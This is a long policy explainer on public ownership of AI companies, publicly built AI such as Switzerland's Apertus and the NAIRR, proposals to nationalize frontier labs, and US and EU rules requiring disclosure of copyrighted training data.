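A plan that covered the whole industry would be more substantial. Sanders's office values a 50 percent stake in the companies covered by his bill at $7 trillion, so a 5 percent stake would be worth $700 billion, or about $2,060 per person. That could pay each person roughly $100 a year, which would be a welcome bonus but could not replace anyone's wages. Investors told Axios that OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt, and these figures support that view if the goal is to protect people from losing their income to AI.

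### Owning a company and regulating it

The main objection is that a government that profits when AI companies grow has a reason to regulate them weakly. Neil Chilson, a Republican who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, fears that the government would become "more focused on ensuring that its investment pays off" than on protecting the public.

Suppose regulators want to delay a new model for three months of safety tests, and the delay would cut the value of a $3 trillion company by 10 percent. With a 2 percent stake, the public would lose $6 billion on paper. People could see that loss the same day, but they would never see the benefit if the tests prevented a disaster.

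This argument needs some qualification. If a financial interest alone made regulators lenient, corporate tax would already have done so, because the government takes 21 percent of these companies' profits. A 2 percent stake would add only about 1.6 percentage points.

But owning shares in one AI company, unlike taxing them all, would give the government a reason to favor that company. It taxes OpenAI and its rivals at the same rate, but if it owned part of OpenAI alone, it would gain when OpenAI took customers from Google. Share prices also move immediately, and presidents like to take credit for them. When he talked about Intel, Trump said he "should be a stockbroker."

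A company that gives shares may also expect something in return. Mallaby cites a New York Times report that the Commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, called technology executives, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, to urge them to consider Intel for their chips. Those calls may have helped the public's investment, but Intel's competitors had no such help from a cabinet secretary, and private shareholders received about 90 percent of any gain.

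Lutnick was also one of the officials who negotiated with OpenAI over the release of its GPT-5.6 models this summer. The report of the 5 percent offer appeared about a week before OpenAI got permission to release them widely. There is no public evidence that the offer influenced the decision. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during the talks. Anthropic got the government to lift export controls on two of its models after adding cybersecurity safeguards, apparently without offering any shares.

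The government can also put pressure on companies. A company that needs a permit is not entirely free to refuse when the government asks for shares, and Harrell suspects that some companies have agreed under duress. An administration could threaten strict regulation to get a stake, then relax the rules once it owned one.

Making the shares passive would keep officials from voting on a company's decisions, but it would not have stopped Lutnick's calls, because the government's Intel shares are already passive. Sandler argues in *State Capitalism in America* that the government, like an activist investor, has great leverage over companies despite holding small stakes. Its power comes much more from permits, contracts and tariffs than from votes. Passive shares also give the public no say over how a company develops AI.

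An independent manager would help more. In 2009 the Federal Reserve put the government's majority stake in the insurer AIG into a trust run by three independent trustees. Similar trustees for AI shares could decide how to vote and when to sell without consulting the officials who regulate AI, though those officials would still know that the Treasury gains when the shares rise. A private trust might be safer than a manager inside the government, whom Congress would find it hard to protect from dismissal after the Supreme Court's June ruling on the Federal Trade Commission.

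A broad fund is the best protection against favoritism. If a government favor moved $100 billion of value from Google to OpenAI, a fund with 2 percent of each would gain nothing, while a fund with 2 percent of OpenAI alone would gain $2 billion. But a broad fund would still profit from weak rules for the whole industry, because large technology companies make up so much of the stock market. It would also be weaker insurance against job losses, because less of its money would be in AI. And if companies started the fund by donating their own shares, it would have to sell many of them to become broad.

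Anthropic's accounts avoid part of the problem. Individuals, not the Treasury, would own the shares, so an official could not improve the government's own finances by approving a model. Politicians would still worry about voters' balances, as they already do about retirement savings.

### State investment funds in Britain and China

Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to support domestic AI startups and reduce its dependence on foreign AI. At about $675 million, the fund is roughly one-ninetieth the size of the $60 billion stake in Axios's example. Unlike in OpenAI's offer, the state pays for its shares and the companies need the money. The conflict of interest is small for now because regulators worry mainly about a few giant developers, but it would grow if one of the startups became that large. It is too early to judge the fund's returns.

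China has much more experience, with government venture capital funds that have invested in AI for over a decade. Among Chinese AI companies that received both government and private venture capital, the government invested first in 71 percent of cases, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Private investors may have taken the government's money as a sign that a company was good, or that officials would support it. The order alone doesn't prove either explanation, because state funds might prefer younger companies. But the economists Martin Beraja, Wenwei Peng, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that government funds tended to back companies with weaker records than private funds did, and that private investors often followed. This suggests that the government's backing itself helped attract private money.

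Mallaby suspects that OpenAI wants the same effect. He thinks that, ahead of a public offering, investors would see a government stake as a sign that Washington will steer contracts to the company. If he is right, OpenAI could recover the value of a stake it donated.

The Chinese government's investments often give it some power over a company's decisions, and the stake doesn't have to be large. In 2021 a state-backed company took 1 percent of a Beijing subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, along with one of the subsidiary's three board seats. It is hard to tell how much such stakes change companies' behavior, since the Chinese government can also give orders to companies it doesn't own. But the ByteDance deal shows that the terms attached to shares can matter far more than the size of the stake.

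### Why some companies want this, and why critics don't

Giving the government a small stake voluntarily could help an AI company avoid having to give up a large one. If an owner sees a one-in-ten chance that Congress will take half the company, the expected loss is 5 percent, so giving up 5 percent to remove that risk would cost nothing on balance. The current Congress is very unlikely to pass the Sanders bill, but companies have to think about later Congresses. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, said in June that he had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Altman and Trump also hope that people will like AI more if they own some of it.

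Critics on the right fear a merger of government and business. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in response to Sanders that nationalizing AI would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could end in a Chinese-style system of social control. He has also cautioned against government stakes more generally, partly because of what Democrats might do with them. The American Action Forum says that businesses might choose an AI product for its political connections instead of its quality.

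Many critics on the left think the companies would give up too little. The security expert Bruce Schneier said the Sanders bill would leave "tech oligarchs" in control while giving the government a conflict of interest (Boulard, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Introduces Bill Designed to Create Greater Public Ownership*). That criticism applies even more to a small, non-voting stake. Futurism objected that OpenAI's fund would tie people's welfare to the technology industry's booms and busts. Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called for simply taxing the companies instead.

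Lichtenberg considers it a bailout for the government to take a stake in companies that lose billions of dollars a year. OpenAI's internal documents projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026. The charge is fair if the government buys new shares, because the company can use the money to cover its losses. But the charge is wrong if the shares are donated, because they would bring OpenAI no cash and cost taxpayers nothing.

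Directors who donated a stake to the government would have to justify the gift to the other shareholders. At a valuation of $1 trillion, which OpenAI has been seeking for its public offering, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion. OpenAI's directors could point to its public mission, since it is a public benefit corporation and must legally weigh the public's interests as well as its owners' profits. They could also argue that the gift would win the government's goodwill, which critics suspect is its purpose.

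## AI systems built and run by public bodies

A government that owns shares in an AI company still depends on the company's managers and engineers to build the models. It could instead have public employees build them, or supply computing power to people outside the big companies. Governments already do both on a small scale. Some American writers want the federal government to take over the leading laboratories.

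### Switzerland's open model

Two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) released a language model called Apertus in September 2025, without needing a law specific to the project. The core team had 17 members (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025), and two of the advisers came from the law firm Vischer. CSCS contributed more than 10 million chip-hours on its Alps supercomputer, and the ETH Board, which supervises both universities, also provided funding (EPFL, *Apertus*).

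Most open-weight developers publish only the finished model's parameters. The Apertus team also opened its training data, code and methods to inspection, and the model's license lets anyone use or adapt it, even commercially. The training text covers more than 1,000 languages, including Romansh and Swiss German, and 40 percent of it is not in English (Swiss AI Initiative's *About Apertus*).

The larger version has 70 billion parameters and learned from 15 trillion fragments of text, so the usual rule of thumb gives:

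6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a sixth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 in 2024. The main run lasted roughly three months, took over 6 million chip-hours and used up to 4,096 of the 10,752 Nvidia chips in the main part of Alps (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*, 2026). Renting 10 million chip-hours at $2 to $3 each would cost $20 million to $30 million, excluding salaries.

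On general language tests, Apertus did about as well as the Llama 3.1 model of the same size, which was more than a year older, but it was weaker at mathematics and programming. It is far behind the best commercial models of 2026. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that it "is not about competing with frontier models from private companies" (CSCS, 2026). Version 1.5, released in July 2026, is an upgrade of the first model rather than a new one, and can also handle images and sound.

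People use Apertus mainly where they need to know what is in a model or keep their data in-house. The canton of Ticino translates sensitive government documents with it, so the text never goes to a commercial provider. A newsroom in Basel runs its own copy to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who contradict themselves.

The project had to share its computer with climate scientists and many others, and preparing the training text slowed the storage system for everyone. When the team checked which websites had opted out of AI training, the traffic looked so much like a cyberattack that internet providers raised alarms, and blocking it could have cut off other researchers. Machines kept crashing because of a known operating system flaw that had had a fix since 2022. CSCS now has better tools and procedures for handling these problems, so a second large run should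 go more smoothly.

### Computing power for American researchers

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) connects American researchers and teachers to computers, data and models that other organizations provide. It does not build models itself. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, launched it as a pilot in January 2024. NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026).

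The pilot relied heavily on gifts. NSF counts more than 25 private partners, and Government Executive (2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them. NSF announced that the cloud company Voltage Park had promised a million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Split equally among 900 teams, that would give each about 1,100 hours, or eight chips for six days, enough to adapt a small model or test an existing one thoroughly. The whole gift would cover only about a sixth of the main Apertus run.

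In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for an operations center, which the San Diego Supercomputer Center will run with its counterpart in Texas. The money pays for coordination, not for research or new computers, according to GrantExec's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*. NSF has a separate $100 million program for state and regional computing hubs.

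The *CREATE AI Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would give NAIRR a permanent legal basis. An NSF office would run it, draw up its budget and publish an annual report. Universities, nonprofits and federal agencies could apply for access, and so could small businesses that have received federal funding. The office could charge fees but would have to offer a free tier as far as its funds allowed. The bill does not authorize a specific sum, so NAIRR could become permanent but remain very small.

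The House Science Committee approved its version, H.R. 2385, by 29 votes to 0 on June 25, according to LegiScan's *CREATE AI Act of 2025* (2025). Neither chamber has passed the bill, and it will expire when this Congress ends on January 3. Its sponsor in the House, Jay Obernolte, has also included the idea in a draft framework that would override many state AI laws, Roll Call (2026) reported. This could stall the proposal, because overriding state laws is much more contentious.

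### California's cloud without a budget

California's plan, as written, is more ambitious. Its 2025 law on frontier developers also provides for CalCompute, a cloud computing platform that the state would own, preferably housed at the University of California. A group of 14 unpaid members is supposed to design it and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027.

The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the project, explains that the state cannot form the group until the legislature provides money. The legislature had provided none by May 2026. The state's tracker, the California Government Operations Agency's *Report Section 11546.8 of the Government Code*, showed no report in August. One outside group has tried to raise donations on the funding site Manifund to write the report itself. With less than a month until the deadline, CalCompute exists in law but has no computer, budget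 or board.

### What public budgets can buy

Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, and Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together plan up to $520 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). The table shows how long Amazon takes to spend the equivalent of various public sums. The figure for all federal research comes from *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026).

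| Public spending | Amount | Time Amazon takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR operations center | $7 million a year | 17 minutes |
| Chip time for Apertus (estimate) | $20–30 million in total | About an hour |
| NSF's state and regional hubs | $100 million in total | 4 hours |
| All federal research and development | $200 billion a year | 11 months |

A public laboratory could not compete at the frontier on a budget close to present levels. Coles and colleagues note that countries and companies have announced data centers with 100,000 chips. At 2025 H100 prices, the chips alone would cost about $3 billion, a third of NSF's annual budget. The laboratory would also need buildings, power and highly paid engineers, and it would have to replace the chips every few years. The United States could afford this if Congress funded it as a permanent program at tens of billions of dollars a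 year, but Switzerland would need partners.

A system for courts, schools or science costs far less to run. Suppose a court system translates a million pages a year with a model the size of Apertus, and each page and its translation come to 1,500 fragments of text. At two operations per parameter for each fragment, and a cautious 10¹⁴ operations per second for each chip, the job takes:

(2 × 70 billion × 1,500 × 1 million) ÷ 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.1 million seconds

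That is under 600 chip-hours, or less than $2,000 at $3 an hour. The court would spend much more on people to check the translations.

So money is a minor obstacle for many public services. But a court could download a company's open-weight model, which would often be more capable than Apertus, and run it just as privately. Training a new model makes sense mainly when the public body needs to know exactly what went into it, or needs it to work in a language that companies neglect. It also protects the public body in case companies stop publishing their models.

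### Why have a public alternative

*Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) argues for public AI that is accountable to voters instead of shareholders. This AI would carry no advertising, be trained only on properly licensed material and be designed to be useful rather than to replace people. Schneier and Sanders see it as a complement to regulation, and think it is far more likely to change how companies behave than the public shareholding that Senator Bernie Sanders proposes.

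Public AI can put that pressure on companies only if their customers are willing to switch. Customers could switch to a public model at the level of Apertus for translation and document searches, but not for advanced programming. Free open-weight models already push prices down, so the main effect of such a public model would be to show companies and their customers that a developer can document its training data and still build a useful product.

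NAIRR is a weaker check on private power because some of its computing comes from companies that researchers may want to scrutinize. A team studying flaws in OpenAI's models might hesitate if OpenAI had helped supply its resources. State-owned machines like those planned for CalCompute would avoid this problem.

Public AI projects can also face pressure to hurry, even without a profit motive. CSCS temporarily gave the Apertus team extra machines to meet its release deadlines, and Coles and colleagues describe the stress on engineers when something broke as publication dates approached. This did no harm because Apertus is not a dangerous model. A national laboratory building frontier models would face elections, budget hearings and rivalry with other countries, all of which could push it to release a model too early.

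If a government controls a model that people use to learn about politics, a minister who dislikes its answers about an election could have them changed, perhaps without anyone outside the government noticing. Putting universities in charge of the model gives some protection against this. The open release of Apertus gives more, because anyone can keep an old copy and compare its answers with those of a new version. Courts have a particular reason to run their own copies, since the government is a party to many of their cases.

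### Proposals to take over the frontier

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that by 2026 or 2027 the U.S. government would be considering whether it needed a government-led AI project. No bill in Congress would create one. The closest, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over their code, training data and parameters on request, or pay at least $1 million a day.

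The program would also draw up options for managing superintelligence if it seemed likely to arrive, "including potential nationalization". The bill calls only for a study of a takeover and provides no money for one. It has been in the Senate Commerce Committee since September 2025 and will lapse in January too. Democrats will then hold both chambers, but with only 56 senators they will still need Republican votes for anything this contentious, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

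Schneier and Sanders propose that the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic if the companies fail financially. It would split each company in two, with national laboratories developing the models and local or regional utilities running them as they run water and electricity. Researchers would earn civil service pay, and investors and executives would get no generous payout.

This plan would be cheap only after share prices collapsed. Schneier and Sanders published it in August, when technology shares were falling. In November, investors valued Anthropic at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day on the stock market (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Buying it at that price would cost almost nine years' worth of federal research spending. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the companies instead of rescuing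 them, but the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes.

Salaries could be as large an obstacle to public ownership as the purchase price. A government that bought an AI company's computers and model parameters could not make the engineers stay, and if the best of them left for higher pay elsewhere, the public would own a model that was soon out of date. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that even China has reason to avoid formal takeovers, because its laboratories could lose their best researchers and slow down. Beijing can instead steer them through permits, procurement and access to chips.

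The Cairo Review expects Washington to take a similar path, with private laboratories working under growing government control. An executive order this summer created a voluntary process for the government to examine new models for 30 days before release. In June the government also secured restrictions on access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model after learning of a possible way around its safeguards. Officials can therefore already delay a model without owning it, though it is unclear who has the authority to decide.

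### Whether one project would be safer

If one national project replaced several competing companies, it could stop to fix a problem without losing customers. Guards and security engineers could concentrate on protecting one set of model parameters. A government that controlled all frontier development could also promise other countries a pause and keep that promise.

A made-up example shows how much this might help. Suppose five companies each have a separate 2 percent chance a year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

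1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6 percent

A single project that was as careful as each company would reduce the risk to 2 percent, and it would be the safer choice unless it became almost five times as dangerous as one of the companies. But the companies use similar methods, so their risks are not fully independent. If a flaw in those methods would cause all five to fail at about the same time, the total risk is already close to 2 percent, and merging them would barely reduce it.

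Merging them would also remove some of the people who might catch the flaw. Companies test one another's models, outside groups such as METR investigate incidents, and an engineer who objects can resign and work for a competitor. A secret government project could shut out the investigators and leave the engineer no competitor to join. The government would then be inspecting its own project. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power in the United States until Congress split it up in 1974, after years of complaints that it was too lenient. A single AI project would need an independent inspector with the power to stop it, ideally one who reported to Congress.

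A national project might not end the AI race either. The Cairo Review warns that the more closely American laboratories work with the national security agencies, the more Beijing will treat the laboratories as part of a military effort. Such a project could replace competition between companies with competition between governments, which have more money and can keep more secrets.

R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) objects that every major technology prompts calls for central control in the name of safety or jobs. That history is a reason to ask for evidence, but it does not show whether AI is more dangerous than earlier technologies.

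The concentration of power is a more serious objection to public ownership. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The company had no democratic mandate to set military policy, but its refusal forced the government to argue its case in public. If the government owned the only frontier laboratory, it could use the same model in the army, the police and the tax office without asking anyone outside government. Congress and the courts could still object, but only if they knew about these uses.

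## Copyright bills that would reveal what AI was trained on

Two bills in Congress would make AI developers reveal which copyrighted works they used to train their models. The TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand to know whether their own work was used. The CLEAR Act would make developers list the works in a public database. Neither bill would require developers to get permission or pay to train on these works.

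### From suspicion to subpoena under the TRAIN Act

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot about a minor character in a book of hers that sold 900 copies, and the chatbot accurately describes a scene that no review mentions. She suspects that the developer trained its model on the book. Under current law she would have to sue the developer to demand its records, and a judge might dismiss the suit early if she had only a hunch.

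The *TRAIN Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in 2025, would let an author get a subpoena, a legal order to hand over records, against an AI developer before deciding whether to sue. She would apply to the clerk of any federal district court and swear that she honestly believed the developer had used her work and that she would use the records only to protect her rights. If the paperwork was in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without asking a judge. She could apply even if her publisher held the copyright and paid her royalties, and even if nobody had registered the book with the U.S. Copyright Office.

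The developer would have to give her copies of her work from its training material, or records that identified it "with certainty". It would have to act "expeditiously", but the bill sets no deadline in days. She could ask only about her own works. She could not pass the records on without authorization or consent, which would make it harder for authors to pool their evidence.

If the developer ignored the subpoena, a court could hold it in contempt. In a later infringement suit, the court would presume that the developer had copied her book unless the developer showed otherwise. This presumption would help her less than it seems to, because leading developers sued by authors have mostly argued that copying the books was legal rather than denied copying them.

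She would have to register the book before suing for infringement. Owners who registered in time can claim between $750 and $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, without proving any loss. If she registered only after the copying, she would have to prove her losses, which might be very small for a book that sold 900 copies.

The bill applies to companies and to state and local agencies that make, own or substantially modify a generative model and help train it. It exempts noncommercial end users but not small companies or universities. A startup that retrained an open-weight model on its own documents would count as a developer, though it might know nothing about the data behind the original model. A firm that only compiles and sells training data would probably not be covered, since it makes no model.

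### Searching a public list under the CLEAR Act

The *CLEAR Act*, a 2026 bill in the U.S. Congress, would give the same novelist a database she could search without first suspecting that her work had been used. Developers would have to send the Copyright Office a notice containing "a sufficiently detailed summary" of each copyrighted work in their training data. They would have to do so at least 30 days before using a generative model commercially, even internally, or releasing it, even free of charge.

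Developers would have to file notices for older models too. That deadline could be as late as 390 days after the bill became law: 180 days until the law took effect, up to 180 for the Copyright Office to write rules, and 30 to file. A developer that released a new model before the rules appeared would have to file a notice without knowing what form it should take.

The database would cover only registered works and certain sound recordings from before 1972. Copyright protects a novel as soon as the author writes it down, even without registration, so many self-published books and almost all blog posts would be missing. The law firm Snell & Wilmer expects this limit to encourage more owners to register (*Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners*, 2026). The bill does not make clear whether a developer would have to amend its notice if an author registered a book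 after the model's release.

If her book was on the list, she could ask for a license or sue for infringement. Copyright owners have three years to sue. Most courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or reasonably should have, so a developer could argue that the three years began with its public notice.

If the novelist had registered her book and the developer left it off its list, she could sue over the missing notice, even if the training itself was legal. The court could impose a penalty of at least $5,000, make the developer pay her legal costs and order it to stop using the book until it filed the notice. Engineers cannot cut one novel out of a finished model, but the developer could satisfy the order by adding the book to its list. The penalty would go to the Copyright Office, and the novelist would get only her legal costs. Snell & Wilmer compares this to a bounty, though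 a bounty normally goes to the person who brings the case.

The $5,000 minimum applies to "each instance" of failing to submit a notice. Since a developer files one notice for each model, a court could treat a notice that omitted 10,000 books as one failure or as 10,000. Either way, a developer would owe at most $2.5 million a year in these penalties.

To win, the novelist would still need evidence that the developer had used her book. She could get it with a subpoena under the TRAIN Act, but the CLEAR Act gives her no way to do so. The bills would work much better together, because copyright owners could use subpoenas to check whether the public lists were complete.

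### What the courts have decided about training

By one count, copyright owners have filed over 150 lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Copyright Law* (2026). Most depend on fair use, a doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the original work, how much of it was copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

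In June 2025 two federal judges in Northern California ruled that training a language model on books was fair use. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* called generative AI "quintessentially transformative", meaning that Anthropic used the books for a very different purpose from their original one. But he held that the company had no right to download pirated books and keep them in a central library. Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of the roughly 500,000 books covered, before legal fees. The court approved the settlement in July 2026.

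In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a different judge accepted even the use of pirated books, because Meta had downloaded them to train its AI. But he suggested that other authors might win if they could show that AI-generated books were taking sales from theirs. The *Bartz* judge took a narrower view of which market losses count.

The only appeals court to rule on AI training dealt with a system that did not generate anything. In September 2026 the Third Circuit decided against Ross Intelligence, a defunct startup that had used Westlaw's summaries of legal points to train a competing search tool. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* that the court looked at what the finished product was for and found that it served the same purpose as Westlaw. Publishers will probably use this reasoning against chatbots that answer questions about the news.

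Two larger cases were still undecided in November. Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says* reported that in October the judge in the music publishers' suit against Anthropic seemed open to the argument that training on song lyrics was fair use. Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'* reported that she called the company's arguments "slippery" at a later hearing. In New York, publishers who claim rights in 10.8 million works were waiting for a ruling in the New York Times' case against OpenAI (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). The Justice Department has sided with OpenAI.

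Training a generative model on books that the developer bought looks lawful so far, but only trial courts have ruled on it, and other judges need not follow them. In *Bartz*, Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books, which neither bill would require a developer to disclose. Under the TRAIN Act, a developer might hand over a copy that contained a clue, such as a pirate site's file name, but it could instead send only a record of the title. If Congress amended both bills to require developers to disclose the source of each copy, copyright owners could judge much better whether they had a claim.

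### What owners could do with the information

Supporters argue that copyright owners cannot license their work or sue over its use if they don't know it was used. Mary Rasenberger, who runs the Authors Guild, said the CLEAR Act would let authors learn of a use and "demand a license", according to *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis’ Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (Office of Senator Adam Schiff, 2026). A developer that keeps its data secret faces fewer claims and so has less reason to pay. If thousands of owners could prove that it had used their work, buying licenses might cost it less than fighting lawsuits.

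The bargaining power that copyright owners would gain from disclosure depends on the courts. If higher courts decide that training is fair use, a developer can refuse to pay for it, however many works it discloses. The information would still help in disputes over what a model produces. An author who claims that a chatbot's story infringes her novel must show that the developer copied the novel, and the Congressional Research Service notes that evidence the model was trained on it might help her do so.

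Large publishers and record companies would gain the most. A copyright suit in federal court can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so nobody would bring one alone over a $3,000 claim. The novelist would need a class action, or an organization that negotiates for many authors at once, as songwriters already have. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House has suggested Congress consider letting copyright owners negotiate collectively with AI companies without antitrust liability. Without some way to act together, most individual authors would probably earn very little from disclosure, even though they would learn a lot from it.

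### The work of identifying every work

The main practical objection to these bills is the amount of material involved. In the lyrics case, Anthropic said it had trained on the lyrics along with billions of other copyrighted items, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026).

The CLEAR Act would require a developer to work out which items in its training data are registered with the Copyright Office. The Office's catalog lists titles and owners, not the works themselves, so software cannot simply compare the training data with the registered works. A web page may quote a registered poem without naming the poet, and a photograph may carry no name at all. At one minute per work, checking the 10.8 million works in the New York case would take one person about 90 years of full-time work. Software could do most of the checking for books and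 newspapers, but it would miss many photographs.

A request under the TRAIN Act is much easier to answer, because the copyright owner can supply the text to search for. In 2024 Jiacheng Liu and colleagues released Infini-gram, an index that can find a phrase among 5 trillion fragments of text in a fraction of a second. Building such an index costs money, but a developer could use the same one for every request. Finding a melody or an altered picture is harder than finding text.

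Neither bill exempts small developers. Under the CLEAR Act, a student who wanted to post a homemade image model online for free would have to file a notice a month in advance. A small team that publishes its training data, like the one behind Apertus, would still have to compile a list summarizing each work, because the bill requires both the summaries and a link to any public dataset. Congress could fix this by accepting a complete, searchable dataset in place of the list.

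Bria, an AI company that trains only on licensed content, endorsed the CLEAR Act and said the burden belongs on developers. A company that buys its data has contracts showing what it bought, so compliance would cost it little. Developers that collected their material from the web would bear most of the cost. That is fair if they should have asked permission, but much less fair if courts decide they never needed it.

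### Speculative requests and missing records

The TRAIN Act requires a copyright owner to have a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer used the work. The belief has to be honest, but the owner doesn't need evidence for it. Anthropic has told the court that it had to collect essentially all publicly available text for a general-purpose model, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic replies that it needed essentially all public web text* (2026). Almost anyone who has posted a story online could therefore swear to that belief. Courts could punish owners who asked in bad faith, but not the much larger number who might ask sincerely.

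The sponsors modeled the procedure on subpoenas against internet piracy, according to the Office of Senator Peter Welch's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025*. Record companies obtained well over a thousand of those subpoenas in 2003, before an appeals court limited their use, so a very large number of requests is a realistic worry. Developers would have some protection, because the ordinary rules let them ask a judge to cancel or narrow an overly burdensome subpoena. A small fee for each request would also help limit the number.

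A more serious weakness of both bills is that they can punish developers for keeping honest records. The TRAIN Act does not require anyone to keep records. A company that deleted its training data before any dispute arose could truthfully say it had nothing to hand over, and the bill does not settle whether that would count as failing to comply. A competitor that kept its records would have to give them to people who might sue it.

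Under the CLEAR Act, a truthful notice could amount to an admission. Suppose a developer listed 500,000 registered books and a court later ruled that copying them was illegal. Even at the lowest amount the law allows for each book, the damages would be:

500,000 × $750 = $375 million

A developer that filed no notice would owe at most $2.5 million a year in penalties. A court could still order it to file, but only after a copyright owner had sued and shown that it used her work. A developer that doubted the legality of its own training would therefore have a strong reason not to file. Congress could bar owners from using the notices as evidence of infringement, but the notices would then lose most of their value to owners. A better bill would require developers to keep records for several years and punish false or missing notices much more heavily. Developers could still raise trade-secret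 and free-speech objections, as they can against disclosure laws already in force.

### What changed after the 2024 bills failed

Schiff introduced the forerunner of the CLEAR Act, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act, in April 2024, when he was still in the House. It lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. It too would have required notice 30 days before a release and set a minimum penalty of $5,000, but it covered all copyrighted works and gave owners no right to sue. The new bill would let owners sue and seek court orders and legal fees, but it caps the penalties. It also covers only registered works, so it would be better than the earlier bill for authors who have registered their books but would exclude those who have not.

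Welch's first TRAIN Act failed in the same Congress. AGORA's *TRAIN Act* preserves its text, which also covered companies that merely deploy a model, so a bank that used a chatbot could have received a subpoena about training it knew nothing about. The text did not expressly limit copyright owners to records of their own works, require them to keep the records confidential or provide sanctions for bad-faith requests. The current bill does all three, which answers some of the worries about speculative requests but does not address missing records.

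Neither new bill has made much progress. The TRAIN Act went to the judiciary committees of both chambers, according to GovInfo, and the CLEAR Act started with a single cosponsor, Utah Republican John Curtis. Both are due to lapse in January. Giella reports that the White House wants Congress to leave the question of fair use to the courts. Both bills do that, so the administration could support them next year without giving up its view that training is legal.

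## Training-data disclosure laws in California and the European Union

California and the European Union already require AI developers to publish a summary of their training data as a whole. Neither law lets copyright owners find out whether a particular work was used, which the TRAIN and CLEAR Acts would. But companies' responses to these laws do show how much they reveal when they can largely choose the level of detail.

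### What California requires

AB 2013 applies to anyone who makes or substantially modifies a generative AI system and offers it to the public in California, even for free. It covers systems released since January 1, 2022. Developers had until January 1, 2026, to post documentation on their websites, and they must do so again before each new release or major update. According to the text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), they must post a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers twelve items:

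- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the datasets serve the system's purpose
- the number of data points, which can be a general range, and their types
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data
- whether the data include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- any cleaning or other processing, and the reason for it
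- when the developer collected the data, and when it first used them
- whether the developer used synthetic data, meaning data that an AI system generated

The law exempts systems that serve only to protect security and integrity, systems that only operate aircraft, and defense systems available only to federal bodies. It has no exemption for small companies or universities.

The California law's stated aim was to let consumers compare competing systems and decide how far to trust them, according to Jones Day's *California Bill Will Require Disclosures About Data Used in Training AI Models* (2025). An earlier draft would have required "a description" of the data. After companies objected, lawmakers weakened this to a high-level summary and allowed general ranges, according to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

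AB 2013 does not assign enforcement to any agency. Shen and colleagues expect the state attorney general to rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the twelve items as one violation, a company that posted nothing would owe up to $30,000. Courts have sometimes counted violations by the number of people affected, which could make the total far larger.

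Private citizens can sue only if the missing disclosure cost them money, and they can win a court order or restitution but no penalties. A novelist would find it hard to show that the missing disclosure cost her money, because any loss probably came from the training itself.

### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires a summary of training content from any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the company is based. This rule also covers open-weight models. Unlike California, the EU has a standard form for the summary, the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025).

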